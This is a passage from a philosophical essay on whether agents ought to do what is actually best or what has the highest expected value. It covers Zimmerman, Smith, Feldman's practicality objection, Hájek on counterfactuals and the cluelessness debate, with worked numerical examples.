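Zimmerman's first answer, in *Living with Uncertainty*, was that people who don't know which act is prospectively best ought to do it anyway. He admitted that this was unhelpful, but said that he had rejected objectivism because the doctor's case shows that people shouldn't always do what is actually best, not in order to be helpful. Smith replies that prospectivism is attractive in that case only because the doctor can use it when she can't use objectivism. If everyone were omniscient, we would have no reason to introduce prospectivism.

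Moore could have given the same answer in defense of actual value. Zimmerman's position is also harder to defend than Moore's would be, because Zimmerman relies on a premise about conscientious people. If Harry would conscientiously leave Renee untreated, Zimmerman has to give up either that premise or his theory.

Zimmerman changed his theory in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), conceding that a conscientious Harry would leave Renee untreated. He distinguished the evidence available to a person from the evidence of which the person has "availed" himself. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the revised view counts only probabilities that are credences the agent actually has and is justified in having. If the agent has none, some principle that doesn't use probabilities applies instead. Harry has no such credences about the treatments, so he can leave Renee untreated without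 doing wrong.

The review describes several odd results of the revised view. In one case, you must choose at once between two acts with the same possible benefit, one of which could be disastrous while the other is at worst neutral. You conclude that you ought to take the safer one. Then you get a moment to think, and you realise that your evidence makes disaster very unlikely and the benefit more probable with the riskier act. On the revised view, your first conclusion was correct and your obligation changed while you were thinking, though it would be natural to say that you had been mistaken. An agent that calculates for longer would therefore never discover that it had been wrong about what it ought to do, provided it had used its evidence properly up to then.

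Other people's claims on us also become unstable, because they vary with what we believe. If you borrow a book and forget about it, you may have no obligation to return it, and so its owner may have no right to its return. A defendant whose lawyers have refuted the prosecution's case surely has a right to be acquitted. But if the jurors are prejudiced, the revised view makes this right depend on which of their credences would remain without the irrational ones.

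Krister Bykvist (2018), in *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, thinks the revision has "very troubling substantive implications" that conflict with every traditional moral theory and with Zimmerman's own earlier view. He would give up the premise about conscientiousness instead. He thinks a conscientious person who is uncertain about fundamental moral questions can rationally choose an option that is sure to be wrong. If that is true of moral uncertainty, it is hard to see why it would not be true of Harry. Zimmerman would then not need to revise his theory, but he would lose his main argument against objectivism.

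Spelman argues that the revision does not even stop the regress. Suppose Harry has looked at some evidence and concluded that leaving Renee untreated is his best bet. His colleague tells him that this evidence doesn't justify the belief, but leaves before saying what it does justify. Spelman thinks it would be unreasonably risky for Harry to do whatever he would be justified in thinking best, since he doesn't know what that is. Spelman concludes that Harry ought to do what he believes is best, and that the reasons for moving from objectivism to prospectivism also support moving on to subjectivism.

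But a sensible person usually gives up a belief when he learns that his evidence does not support it. If Harry did so, he would have no opinion about which option is best, and Spelman's subjectivism implies that he would then have no obligation either. Yet he would still need to decide what to do about Renee, and picking a treatment at random would still seem reckless.

### More than one standard

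Mason doesn't revise prospectivism. She argues that objectivists and prospectivists both set a goal and disagree about what that goal should be, so it doesn't matter that some people can't work out how to reach it. For those people, she says, we need a separate, subjective "ought" that takes account of their actual limitations, though she leaves the details for later. She also accepts that objectivists can say the same about the original doctor, which means that cases of this sort can't decide between the two views.

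Smith supplied details in *Making Morality Work* (2018), where she ranks the decision guides that form the lower tier of her theory. An agent should follow the highest-ranked guide that she can use. Graham (2019), reviewing the book, explains that the ranking starts with the criterion of rightness itself, followed by a guide that says to maximize expected value, with value measured by the moral theory in question. At the bottom is a guide that permits every option. Smith doesn't claim to have filled in everything between, but for Harry the ranking might include:

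- Do what is best. Harry would need to know how each option would turn out.
- Maximize expected value. He would need the probabilities.
- Choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He knows enough to do this.
- Do anything. This takes no information at all.

Some guides require very little. In a later paper, Smith imagines a mayor, Katya, who has to cut the city's budget in the least damaging way and can't tell whether to take the money from schools or buses. One possible guide is to do what her predecessor did in similar circumstances. Smith thinks a moral theory needs many guides because relatively few people can estimate which act has the highest expected value. A program that switched to simpler rules as its time ran out would be following a similar ranking of guides.

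People can also be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith therefore adds precepts for ranking the guides, maxims for ranking the precepts, and so on without end. An agent finds guidance at the level where her uncertainty stops. Smith concedes that someone who is uncertain at every level gets no help, but she expects this to be rare. Graham suspects it is common, because people tend to be less sure about more abstract questions. That seems right, since Harry is unlikely to have firm views about maxims for ranking precepts, though he may have them about hands and feet.

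Graham also thinks that Smith's standard for using a theory is too strict. By her definition, a person can use a principle directly only if they fully believe that some act has the feature the principle requires. Suppose pressing a button has an even chance of increasing utility and otherwise does nothing. Graham says that someone who accepts that people ought to maximize utility can obviously use that theory to decide to press it. But his example is easy because pressing the button can't make things worse, whereas each of Harry's options could turn out worse than the others.

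### One "ought" or several?

Smith and Mason both conclude that there is more than one "ought", whereas Zimmerman thinks a person who asks what she ought to do needs a single answer. Andrew Sepielli, in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, calls the parties to this wider dispute Dividers and Debaters. Debaters, among whom he lists Moore, Graham, Zimmerman and Mason, think objectivists and their opponents are arguing about a real question. Dividers, who include Sidgwick, Parfit, Smith and Sepielli himself, distinguish objective from subjective reasons or "oughts" and ask how the two are related.

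Some philosophers worry that an agent with two "oughts" will need a third to choose between them. Sepielli replies that the two never compete from her point of view. If she is sure which act is objectively best, she can do it, and if she isn't, she can't use the objective "ought" to pick out a particular act. The doctor does know that the partial cure is not what she objectively ought to give, but she has already taken that into account in judging that she subjectively ought to give it. Following John Broome, Sepielli compares this to sharing out goods among people. The just distribution may be nobody's first choice, but once we have judged it to be just, we don't have to weigh justice again against what would suit each person best.

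For Sepielli, what someone subjectively ought to do is her best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. This looks promising for an agent that can't finish calculating expected value, since it can still try. But working out which act is the best try may itself take more calculation than the agent has time for, and it then needs to know what to do when it is unsure which act that is. Sepielli discusses a similar regress for people who are uncertain about morality. He observes that nobody is paralysed by doubt about what she "242nd-order subjectively" ought to do, because people stop consciously doubting long before that. He admits that this isn't a complete answer. If the regress ends only because a person stops thinking about her doubts, it is unclear why acting on the result is any better than a leap of faith. Much the same problem arises for a program that stops calculating only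 because it runs out of time.

Dividers also have to accept what Jackson (quoted by Kiesewetter) called an "annoying profusion of 'oughts'". If Harry says that he ought to leave Renee untreated and his colleague says that he ought not to, both can be right.

If the agent runs out of time before it finishes calculating, objectivists will say that it ought to do what is actually best, and that calculating was only a way of trying to find out what that was. Prospectivists who count all the available evidence must say that it ought to do what the finished calculation would favour, so it does wrong if it plays safe, though it may have an excuse. Objectivists say the same about the doctor who gives the partial cure, and prospectivists thought this was a serious fault in objectivism. On Zimmerman's revised view, the agent can act rightly by playing safe, but only because its obligations depend on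 how far it got with the calculation.

Sepielli mentions a reason Debaters may want a single verdict even if nobody needs one to act. Whether we should apologise, compensate someone or step in to stop an act seems to depend on whether the act was wrong. Suppose the hospital's program runs out of time and recommends a partial cure, although its data pointed to a drug that would have cured the patient completely. A Debater will say that whether the hospital owes the patient an apology depends on whether the recommendation was wrong. A Divider can ask directly whether the hospital ought to apologise, given what it now knows, without first deciding whether the recommendation was wrong.

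## Is expected value any easier to find out than actual value?

The doctor's case comes with a list of options, a value for each outcome and the odds. Real doctors have to find all this out for themselves. If they can't, one common reason for preferring expected to actual value disappears.

That reason comes from an old objection to utilitarianism, which Mulgan (2007) sets out in four steps in *Practicality*. Utilitarianism requires us to maximize happiness. If we don't know what would maximize happiness, we can't know what utilitarianism requires. We have no idea what would maximize happiness. So we have no idea what utilitarianism requires.

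The third step is hard to deny if actual happiness is what counts. Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, considers someone deciding how to get to work. He can drive, cycle, take a bus, walk for several hours, or walk the wrong way for an hour and then catch a bus. Very few of the thousands of acts open to him would produce the most pleasure and least pain. Nobody can predict effects precisely enough to identify those few, because one extra second of another driver's anxiety could change which acts they are.

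Expected value seems easier to find out than actual value, since it depends on evidence the agent already has. Mark Timmons, whose textbook is Feldman's main target, thinks a moral theory should provide a procedure that people can use when they deliberate. He says that actual utility fails this test but that we can apparently calculate expected utility, "at least in many cases". In his example, a charity event could be held indoors or outdoors, and he uses values of 2,000, 400 and −80 and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to conclude that it should be indoors. This follows if rain is 80 per cent likely, an indoor event is worth 400 in any weather, and an outdoor one is worth 2,000 if it stays dry and −80 if it rains. The outdoor event then has an expected value of 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × (−80) = 336, which is less than the indoor event's 400.

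Feldman finds similar reasoning in several other writers. Smart brought in probable benefit because we can have only probable beliefs about what our acts will do. Richard Brandt preferred "expectable utility" partly because discussing it would throw light on reasoning that everyone has to do. Jackson wanted a guide that is present to the agent's mind. Bart Gruzalski described a driver who overtakes at a dangerous spot and gets away with it, and denied that the driver acted rightly, because he could not have foreseen his good luck. (That example seems to be more about luck than about practicality.)

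Feldman isn't convinced that the practicality objection has any force, because he thinks Bales answered it by separating the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure. He argues only that utilitarians who do worry about practicality should not turn to expected value, so his argument doesn't affect Mason's argument from goodness.

### Feldman's nine steps

"Maximize expected utility" is a standard and not yet a procedure. Telling people to write down the expected utility of each act and choose the highest doesn't help if they don't know what to write. Feldman therefore spells out what they would have to do:

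1. List the alternatives.
2. Take one of them and list everything that might result from it.
3. Write down how good each of these outcomes would be.
4. Write down how probable each outcome is, given the act and the evidence.
5. Multiply each value by its probability.
6. Add up the products.
7. Go through steps 2 to 6 for every other alternative.
8. Find the highest total.
9. Do an act that has it.

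He then imagines a real doctor trying to follow these steps. She can't complete even the first, because she has too many options. According to a website he consulted, American doctors could prescribe at least 24,000 drugs. She could prescribe any of them at various doses, or any combination, and there are nearly 288 million pairs alone. She could also recommend over-the-counter medicines or recite a prayer.

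Suppose she considers only a few hundred of the most salient alternatives. Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might go, and her evidence still leaves open thousands of outcomes for each drug, perhaps infinitely many. In one, her patient takes an aspirin, loses the bottle, switches to another painkiller and wakes up feeling so much better that he and his wife conceive a child. The child grows up to be as bad as Hitler, and he imprisons someone who would otherwise have been even worse.

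The doctor would have to put a value on this history. Philosophers disagree about what makes outcomes good, and even if she knew that some form of hedonism was true, she could not guess the total. She would also need the history's probability on her evidence. She would then have to do perhaps a thousand multiplications for the first drug. Feldman expects the patient to be "dead and buried" before she finishes them, and she would still have a million alternatives to evaluate.

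To find actual values, someone must know the alternatives, what would follow from each until the end of time, and how good it would be. To find expected values, they must know everything that might follow from each alternative and how good and how probable each possibility is, then do the arithmetic. Feldman calls the first task "daunting" and the second "double-daunting". Six years later, he repeated in *True and Useful* that expected utility is the harder of the two to know. Mark Strasser had anticipated several of these points in *Actual versus probable utilitarianism* (1989), which Feldman discovered after presenting his own paper.

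The comparison rests on the number of facts each task involves, which is a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose a lottery sells a million tickets and draws one at random for a prize of £500,000. The draw has a million possible results, but it is easy to work out that each ticket is worth 50p in expectation. A ticket's actual value depends on only one fact, whether it will win, but nobody can find that out before the draw. Expected value may also be easier for the doctor to find out than actual value, if she can skip most of Feldman's list.

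### Complete histories and endless alternatives

She doesn't need to evaluate complete histories, because she only wants to know which treatment is better. Suppose an outcome's value is the sum of how things go for her patient and how they go in the rest of the world. For treatments A and B:

EV(A) − EV(B) = [EV for the patient(A) − EV for the patient(B)] + [EV for the rest(A) − EV for the rest(B)]

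If she has no reason to expect the rest of the world to go better with one treatment than the other, the second bracket is zero, and she can ignore it without knowing how good the rest of the world will be. Feldman's future dictator or a great benefactor might be born whichever drug she prescribes.

Actual value allows no such shortcut. Rosenqvist discusses Shelly Kagan's suggestion that unforeseeable good and bad effects cancel out when we decide how to act. He grants that this might tell us which act is rational, but not which act is actually best, since for that the unforeseen pleasures and pains would have to balance exactly. The doctor's ignorance of these effects prevents her from knowing the actual values, but may still leave her expectations equal. (Whether it does so for effects in the distant future is disputed.)

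Feldman accepts that she might list only the salient outcomes, but asks how she would know which ones are salient. The formula suggests that they are the ones her evidence makes more likely under one treatment than under another.

She can also consider these outcomes one at a time. Smart pointed out that we can't assign even rough probabilities to total situations, only to the various effects an act might have. Those probabilities are enough if the values of the effects add up. Suppose a cream has a 0.9 probability of curing the rash (value 50) and a 0.2 probability of making the patient drowsy (value −5). Its expected value is 45 − 1 = 44, whether or not the people it cures are the ones it makes drowsy. Twenty such effects can combine in more than a million ways, but the doctor needs only twenty probabilities. She would need more if the values did not add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of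 Philosophy describes Moore's principle of organic unity, on which a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. In that case she would have to consider combinations of effects, but still not the whole history of the world.

Feldman himself later relaxed the demand to list every alternative. In *True and Useful* he imagines someone who has to pick a number between one and a million. She can treat the million options as a group, because she has no reason to think that any number would turn out better than the others.

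The doctor can do something similar with the 24,000 drugs. Suppose a drug for some other illness would either cure the rash completely (50) or leave it as it is (0). Its expected value exceeds the partial cure's 40 only if the chance of a cure is above 80%. She can be confident, without looking up each one, that no gout drug has that good a chance of curing a rash, and any risk of side effects would raise the required chance further.

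But this only eliminates options that are clearly worse. Perhaps a slightly larger dose of the partial cure, or the usual dose with a particular moisturiser, would be worth 40.5. If rightness requires the highest expected value, prescribing the usual dose is then wrong, and the doctor will probably never find out. She can know that the partial cure has a higher expected value than either gamble, but she can seldom know that it beats every other option. Timmons wanted expected value to let people identify the right act, and Feldman is therefore right that it rarely does. Still, missing the best option by half a point matters much less than killing the patient.

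### Numbers nobody has

To calculate expected value, an agent needs a value and a probability for each possible consequence, even if the list is short. Bykvist (2020), in *Consequentialism, ignorance, and uncertainty*, notes that ordinary agents don't know which consequences their acts will have or how to assess all the possible ones. Replacing actual value with expected value doesn't remove the difficulty of assessing them.

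Feldman thinks it would not help to use the doctor's own opinions, because she has none about most outcomes. If asked how likely some complicated history was, she would say she had never thought about it. Gustaf Arrhenius suggested using the values she ought to believe in. Feldman replies that this is worse, since she would have to work out what a more responsible version of herself would think.

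Someone can be more confident of one thing than of another without having a number in mind, and her choices may reveal one. If she would rather bet on a cure than on a coin landing heads, she thinks a cure is more likely than not. Smart cited work by Frank Ramsey, and by Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes, on how to assign numbers to degrees of belief. He wasn't satisfied with it, because it only makes a person's choices consistent with one another, and he wanted objective probabilities. He thought utilitarianism would lack a secure foundation until someone supplied a theory of objective probabilities, but that ordinary prudence would lack one too.

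Oddie and Menzies proposed that people use their best estimate of the chances, which they said requires only materials accessible to an ordinary mind. Feldman compares this to expecting ordinary people to carve statues as beautiful as Michelangelo's *David* because they can easily find a chisel, a hammer and a block of stone. He argues that averaging over every possible value of a chance would take infinitely many calculations.

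A single trial can be enough to estimate a drug's expected value. Suppose the only trial of a drug cured 18 patients and killed 2, and that before the trial every cure rate seemed equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession gives the average over all the possible rates as (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 0.86. With the usual values, the drug's expected value is about 30, which is lower than the partial cure's. The arithmetic is easy, though the assumption about cure rates is open to question.

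The doctor often doesn't need an exact probability. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) represent an uncertain person's beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. One option counts as at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high on every probability in the set. Suppose the doctor can say only that one of the gambles has between a 30 and a 70 per cent chance of curing. Its expected value is then between −55 and 5, so the partial cure is better throughout the range. If the chance were between 90 and 96 per cent, the expected value would be between 35 and 44, and she could not tell from her evidence which treatment was better. Kollin and colleagues think that consequentialists are often in this position once they count everything their acts might lead to.

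Elizabeth Harman, who commented on Feldman's paper at a conference, suggested that people might simply see which option has the greatest expected utility, since we can know something without deriving it from the facts that make it true. Feldman answered that only a mathematical savant could look at long lists of numbers and intuit the result. That may be true of long lists, but Jackson gave no numbers in his doctor example, and most readers see at once what the doctor should prescribe. In *True and Useful*, Feldman stipulates that she has no precise beliefs about values or probabilities, yet he still judges, without a savant's abilities, that the safe treatment "probably" maximizes expected utility.

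### Two kinds of guess

Some defenders of expected value admit that they can't calculate it exactly. Smart describes a man who is thinking of moving to a tropical country. The man expects a pleasanter life there unless the government changes, which is unlikely, or one of his children catches an epidemic disease, which is rather more likely. He weighs these possibilities and decides without using any figures. Smart thinks we can do the same in ethics, where "our imprecise methods must just serve their turn", and that sometimes we may have to toss a penny. But he concedes that people who think they can weigh up probabilities may be deceiving themselves.

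Feldman complains that these philosophers seem to have forgotten that they brought in expected utility because people don't know enough to find the act with the highest actual utility. If guesswork is acceptable, someone who judges acts by actual utility can use it too.

Rosenqvist's warehouse example supports Feldman. A warehouse holds 1,000 barrels of mixed oats and barley, and you have seen only the top layer of two of them. The manager asks for your best guess as to which barrel has the highest ratio of oats to barley. Rosenqvist says you should name the one that looked better rather than toss a coin, so you must have some reason, however weak, to believe it is the best of the thousand. Similarly, a utilitarian who has considered only a few effects of a few acts has some reason to think that one of those acts is actually best.

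But the two kinds of guess can lead to different choices. If the doctor guesses which act is actually best, she will pick one of the gambles, whereas even a very rough estimate of expected value favours the partial cure. At even odds, a gamble is worth 25 plus half the value of death. This exceeds the partial cure's 40 only if death is worth more than 30, so the doctor would have to think that dying was much better than living with a rash. Feldman accepts in his notes that Jackson's example defeats the advice to do what seems best on the evidence.

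The warehouse has no equivalent of the partial cure. The manager wants only the best barrel, and a bad choice does no particular harm.

A defender of actual value could instead estimate how much good each act would actually do and choose the act with the highest estimate. Suppose the doctor is estimating the value of a gamble with equal chances of 50 and −100. An estimate of 50 would be right half the time and 150 too high the other half. By one standard measure, the average of the squared errors, the best estimate is −25, although the gamble will never turn out to be worth that. This is the gamble's expected value, and by the same measure the best estimate for any act is its expected value. So a defender of actual value who guesses in this way ends up using expected value to decide, as some of Feldman's opponents recommend.

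### Published records and competent agents

Feldman makes an exception for doctors with few options, published success rates and plenty of time, who may reasonably calculate expected utilities, though he considers such cases "rare and unusual". Published success rates give the doctor a good idea of a treatment's expected value but don't reveal what will happen to a particular patient, so in these cases expected value is easier to find out than actual value. Feldman admits that a trusted friend could do the calculation for her, but replies that a wise enough sage could also tell her which act is actually best. However, the sage would have to know the future, while the friend needs only the evidence and some skill with numbers.

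*Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* argues for a larger difference. Its premise is that a normative theory can at least sometimes guide action correctly. It argues that this would be impossible if objectivism were true, but that theories based on the available evidence allow it. This requirement is modest, and the doctor with her published records appears to meet it.

Chappell gives the most direct reply to Feldman's later work. In *True and Useful*, Feldman looks for a practical principle to accompany the utilitarian criterion, and requires that it help ordinary people. He imagines a calm, methodical Moral Guide who knows no more facts than the person asking for advice. If that person has reckless moral views, the Guide doesn't criticise them and says only what the person ought to do given those views.

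In *Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures* (2012), Chappell thinks this is bad advice, since a reckless person ought to stop being reckless. In his view, instructions need to work only for reasonably competent people. Instructions that the most confused person could follow would often lead people to act badly. In a companion post, *Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012), he adds that a standard adapted completely to the agent's beliefs and habits of reasoning will recommend whatever she was going to choose anyway, and there is nothing admirable about meeting it.

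Chappell sees no use in instructions that depend on facts nobody could know. Instructions that depend on the agent's evidence are different, because people can often judge their evidence correctly. In the doctor example, even the most competent doctor can't tell which gamble is the cure, but a competent doctor can tell that both are too dangerous. Chappell doesn't endorse Timmons's procedure, however. He doubts that the rational thing to do for people with limited cognitive abilities is as simple as "maximize expected utility".

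## Does every act have a definite actual value and a definite expected value?

Feldman and his critics disagree about whether an act's actual or expected value is harder to find out, but they all assume that both values exist. This assumption is least obvious for acts that an agent decides against. Since she never does such an act, it has no consequences to evaluate, and its actual value is instead the value of what would have followed if she had done it.

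### The coin that nobody tossed

Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub, and that if you had gone, somebody there would have tossed a coin. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) says it is false that the coin would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails, because either might have happened. Robert Stalnaker's theory makes these two statements, which are called counterfactuals, indeterminate instead of false, so neither is true on either view.

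A coin toss in a pub hardly matters, but chance also affects who is born. A few seconds' delay can change which sperm fertilises an egg, and the resulting child will affect the births of many others. Hájek therefore argues that there is no truth about who would have lived if you had gone to the pub, let alone how happy they would have been. If so, the pub visit has no actual value to compare with that of helping the old lady.

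He also imagines a psychopath who could set a doomsday device to destroy the world if a coin lands heads. If the psychopath did this, billions of people might die, but it isn't true that they would. A consequentialist who looks only at what would happen therefore can't count those deaths against the act. She can point out that it would expose billions of people to a risk of death, but being exposed to that risk is not as bad as dying, so she would still understate how wrong the act is.

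The doctor's two gambles are less affected, at least in the short run. One bottle contains a lethal drug, so it is true that the patient would have died if she had given it to him. But the new drug cures or kills purely by chance. If the doctor leaves it in the cupboard, it is neither true that it would have cured her patient nor true that it would have killed him. Its actual value is neither 50 nor −100, and there is no fact about whether it would have been better than the partial cure.

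If the world is deterministic, the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. Hájek thinks this doesn't help much, because "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify exactly how you would have gone. Arriving a millisecond later might lead to a line of tyrants instead of a line of saints. We could evaluate more precisely described acts, but nobody can choose the exact millisecond at which they arrive. Hájek calls this problem "clumsiness", and it would remain even if God told you which millisecond was best. Even an exact description of your movements wouldn't fix the rest of history, because they are only a tiny part of the world.

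### What an objectivist can answer

Some philosophers accept a view that Hájek calls counterfactism and finds incredible. It holds that there is a complete history that would have followed each act, and that this is a basic fact that nothing else explains. Its defenders compare counterfactuals with predictions such as "This coin will land heads", which can be true before the toss even though the outcome is a matter of chance. Hájek replies that the toss makes the prediction true, but nothing ever happens that could make it true that an untossed coin would have landed heads. He adds that the truth of a counterfactual seems to depend on the context in which someone says it, and he doubts that the rightness of an act depends on context in the same way.

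An objectivist could instead count only short-term consequences, described roughly. It is common sense that you would have enjoyed yourself at the pub for an hour or two. But this restriction doesn't help with the doomsday device, whose effects would be immediate.

Hájek proposes replacing counterfactuals with chances. Even if nobody tosses a coin, its chance of landing heads given a toss is one in two. An objectivist can then judge acts by their chance-weighted value, as Oddie and Menzies did. Chance-weighted value is also much less sensitive to small details than outcomes are. Hájek compares it to balls dropping through a board of pegs. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but if you move the point of release to the left, the whole heap of balls moves left. Similarly, we can be almost certain that giving to Oxfam has a higher chance-weighted value than going on a killing spree.

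This seems the best answer for an objectivist, since chances don't depend on what the agent knows. But it gives up the idea that an act's actual results determine whether it is right. If the chance of a bus crash was tiny when Alice bought the ticket, the crash doesn't make her act wrong. And Jackson's argument still applies, since the doctor may not know the chances.

If some acts have no actual value, that might also cause trouble for prospectivists. Andrew Bacon, in *Actual Value in Decision Theory* (2022), holds that the notion of actual value comes before that of expected value. You might turn down a bet on a coin that nobody then tosses. If there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, the bet has no actual value, so its expected value can't be an expectation of its actual value.

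One well-known formula in decision theory weights the value of each outcome by the probability that it would follow if the agent did the act. Suppose the doctor agrees with Hájek about the chancy drug. She then gives zero credence to both "it would cure him" and "it would kill him", so the drug scores 0 × 50 + 0 × (−100) = 0, which ignores the risk of death. Using the probability of each outcome given the act avoids this, because those probabilities still add up to 1. But expected value is then only an average over what might happen, and it can't always be defended as the best estimate of what would happen, because there may be no such fact to estimate.

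### Do distant effects cancel?

Even if every act has an actual value, almost all of it may be hidden from us. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a course handout from 2009, sets out the argument:

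1. Acts that affect who is born have vast consequences that we can't trace, and a great many seemingly trivial acts lead to such acts.
2. So the foreseeable consequences of these acts are a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
3. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether such an act is right.
4. Hitler's starting the Holocaust changed who was born, so we could hardly tell whether it was wrong.
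5. But we can tell. It was wrong, so the theory is false.

Smart thought that the effects of our acts die away like ripples on a pond, and Moore had suggested something similar. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), replies that effects on who is born tend to multiply. She also rejects the suggestion that the good and bad effects will actually balance. Suppose one act is foreseeably better than another by 10, and each of its unforeseeable effects makes things better or worse by 1, with equal probability and independently of the others. In the table, the typical size of the total is its standard deviation, which grows with the square root of the number of effects:

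| Number of unforeseeable effects | Typical size of their total | Probability that the act is actually better | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.82 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.54 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.504 | 10 |

As the unforeseeable effects multiply, we can infer less from the foreseeable advantage about which act is actually better. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act is actually better than another. But the expected advantage doesn't change, since each unforeseeable effect contributes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

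Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, had used the same idea to argue that consequentialists don't need Smart's ripples. A dictator lets you decide whether a prisoner called Smith lives or dies. A coin toss that you can't see determines whether a second prisoner, Jones, will share Smith's fate or suffer the opposite one. Choosing life for Smith saves 1.5 lives in expectation, and choosing death saves 0.5. If another coin toss decides the fate of a third prisoner, Wilson, in the same way, the figures are 2 and 1. You should still spare Smith, even though there is now a one-in-four probability that both the others will get the opposite fate, in which case one fewer prisoner will survive than if you had chosen death.

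Norcross thinks the choice is just as clear with seven million other prisoners. Sparing Smith then saves 3,500,001 lives in expectation, one more than condemning him would. The probability that sparing him will actually save more lives is only about 50.02 per cent, but you have no reason to think the others would do better if he died.

Lenman thought that a reason of this kind would be extremely weak. He imagined commanders choosing between two plans for D-Day, knowing only that one of them would leave a dog with a broken leg. The MIT handout answers that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. That seems right. However trivial the dog's leg looks beside an invasion, it would still be a reason to choose the other plan if the commanders knew of no other difference between the two. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism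 Forum that shares Lenman's title, adds that what matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it, and that unseen consequences surely matter in principle.

In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) gives a statistical reply to Lenman, arguing that we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the consequences of each act.

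However, the cancelling has to be exact. Suppose each of the 10,000 unforeseeable effects has a 0.499 probability of being good and a 0.501 probability of being bad. Each then has an expected value of −0.002, and together they come to −20, which outweighs the foreseeable advantage of 10. So we need a reason to set the probabilities at precisely one half.

The usual reason is the principle of indifference, according to which we should treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Lenman rejects it, as do many philosophers of probability, because it can lead to contradictions. Suppose you know only that a book's cover is a single colour. The probability that it is red seems to be one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if you list ten colours it might be.

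Greaves replies that such cases refute only an unrestricted version of the principle. Medical statisticians often start by assuming that different cure rates are equally likely, and few people would reject medical advice for that reason. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator two centuries later, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves thinks it is intuitively clear that you should give both stories equal credence, even though nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies.

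### When the evidence points both ways

Greaves calls these cases "simple" cluelessness and thinks they are harmless. Her "complex" cases are more troubling because we have some reasons to think the unforeseeable effects of one act will tend to be much better than another's, different reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

Her main example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths averted, but saving children also affects the size of the population, both directly and through later birth rates. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. The fact that they are inconclusive also doesn't mean that each conclusion has a probability of one half.

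One response is to settle on a probability anyway. Another is to represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, as Kollin and colleagues do. To see how this works, suppose that a donation could buy nets that save a child (60) or operations that restore someone's sight (20). Suppose also that saving the child would have further effects through population worth 200 if growth is good and −200 if it is bad, while the operations would have no such effects. If g is the probability that growth is good, the expected value of the nets is

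60 + 200g − 200(1 − g) = 400g − 140

The nets are better than the operations if g is above 0.4. But suppose the evidence supports nothing more precise than a range from 0.3 to 0.7. The table gives the expected values at each end of the range, with a third option that costs the same, nets of a slightly better make:

| | If g = 0.3 | If g = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | −20 | 140 |
| Better nets | −15 | 145 |
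| Operations | 20 | 20 |

The expected value of the nets is a range from −20 to 140, and neither the nets nor the operations are better throughout it. They aren't equally good either. If they were, a small improvement to the nets would make them better than the operations, but the better nets don't beat the operations throughout the range. The better nets do beat the ordinary ones, even though their ranges overlap almost completely, because their expected value is higher by 5 whatever g is. So we have to compare the acts at each probability, not just compare their ranges.

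Greaves considers several rules for choosing in such cases. Suppose the ordinary nets and the operations are the only options:

- A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set. It permits both.
- A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any of them. It permits neither.
- A "supervaluational" rule says it is definitely true that an act is permitted only if every alternative fails to beat it throughout the set in the relevant way, and leaves the disputed cases indeterminate.

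Under the supervaluational rule, an act is definitely permitted if it is best on every probability in the set and definitely forbidden if it is best on none. The nets and the operations are each best on some probabilities but not others, so it is indeterminate whether either is permitted.

Greaves thinks this last rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. If both acts were simply permitted, we could choose between them as calmly as between two identical bales of hay. But she isn't sure how much weight to give the discomfort, because choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make those choices without being paralysed.

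Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the liberal rule, also called maximality, is in tension with many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

Hájek thinks "cluelessness" is the wrong word for the complex cases. Someone who knows her own credences and values can work out the expected values by arithmetic. If her credences are too imprecise to rank her options, there is no answer she has missed. Prospectivists who accept this must allow that sometimes no act has the highest expected value, much as Hájek's objectivists must allow that sometimes no act would have had the best results.

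### Outcomes nobody has thought of

A set of probabilities still requires a list of outcomes. Many doctors who prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness in the late 1950s had not considered that it might deform the limbs of unborn children, so that outcome was missing from their list rather than given too low a probability.

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) calls this problem "unawareness". It includes outcomes that we have thought of but can describe only too coarsely to say how good they would be. He argues that to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give that act the higher expected value. We have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, and it always is once we count all consequences everywhere. He concludes that impartial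 concern for consequences never justifies preferring one act to another, though honesty and compassion can still guide us.

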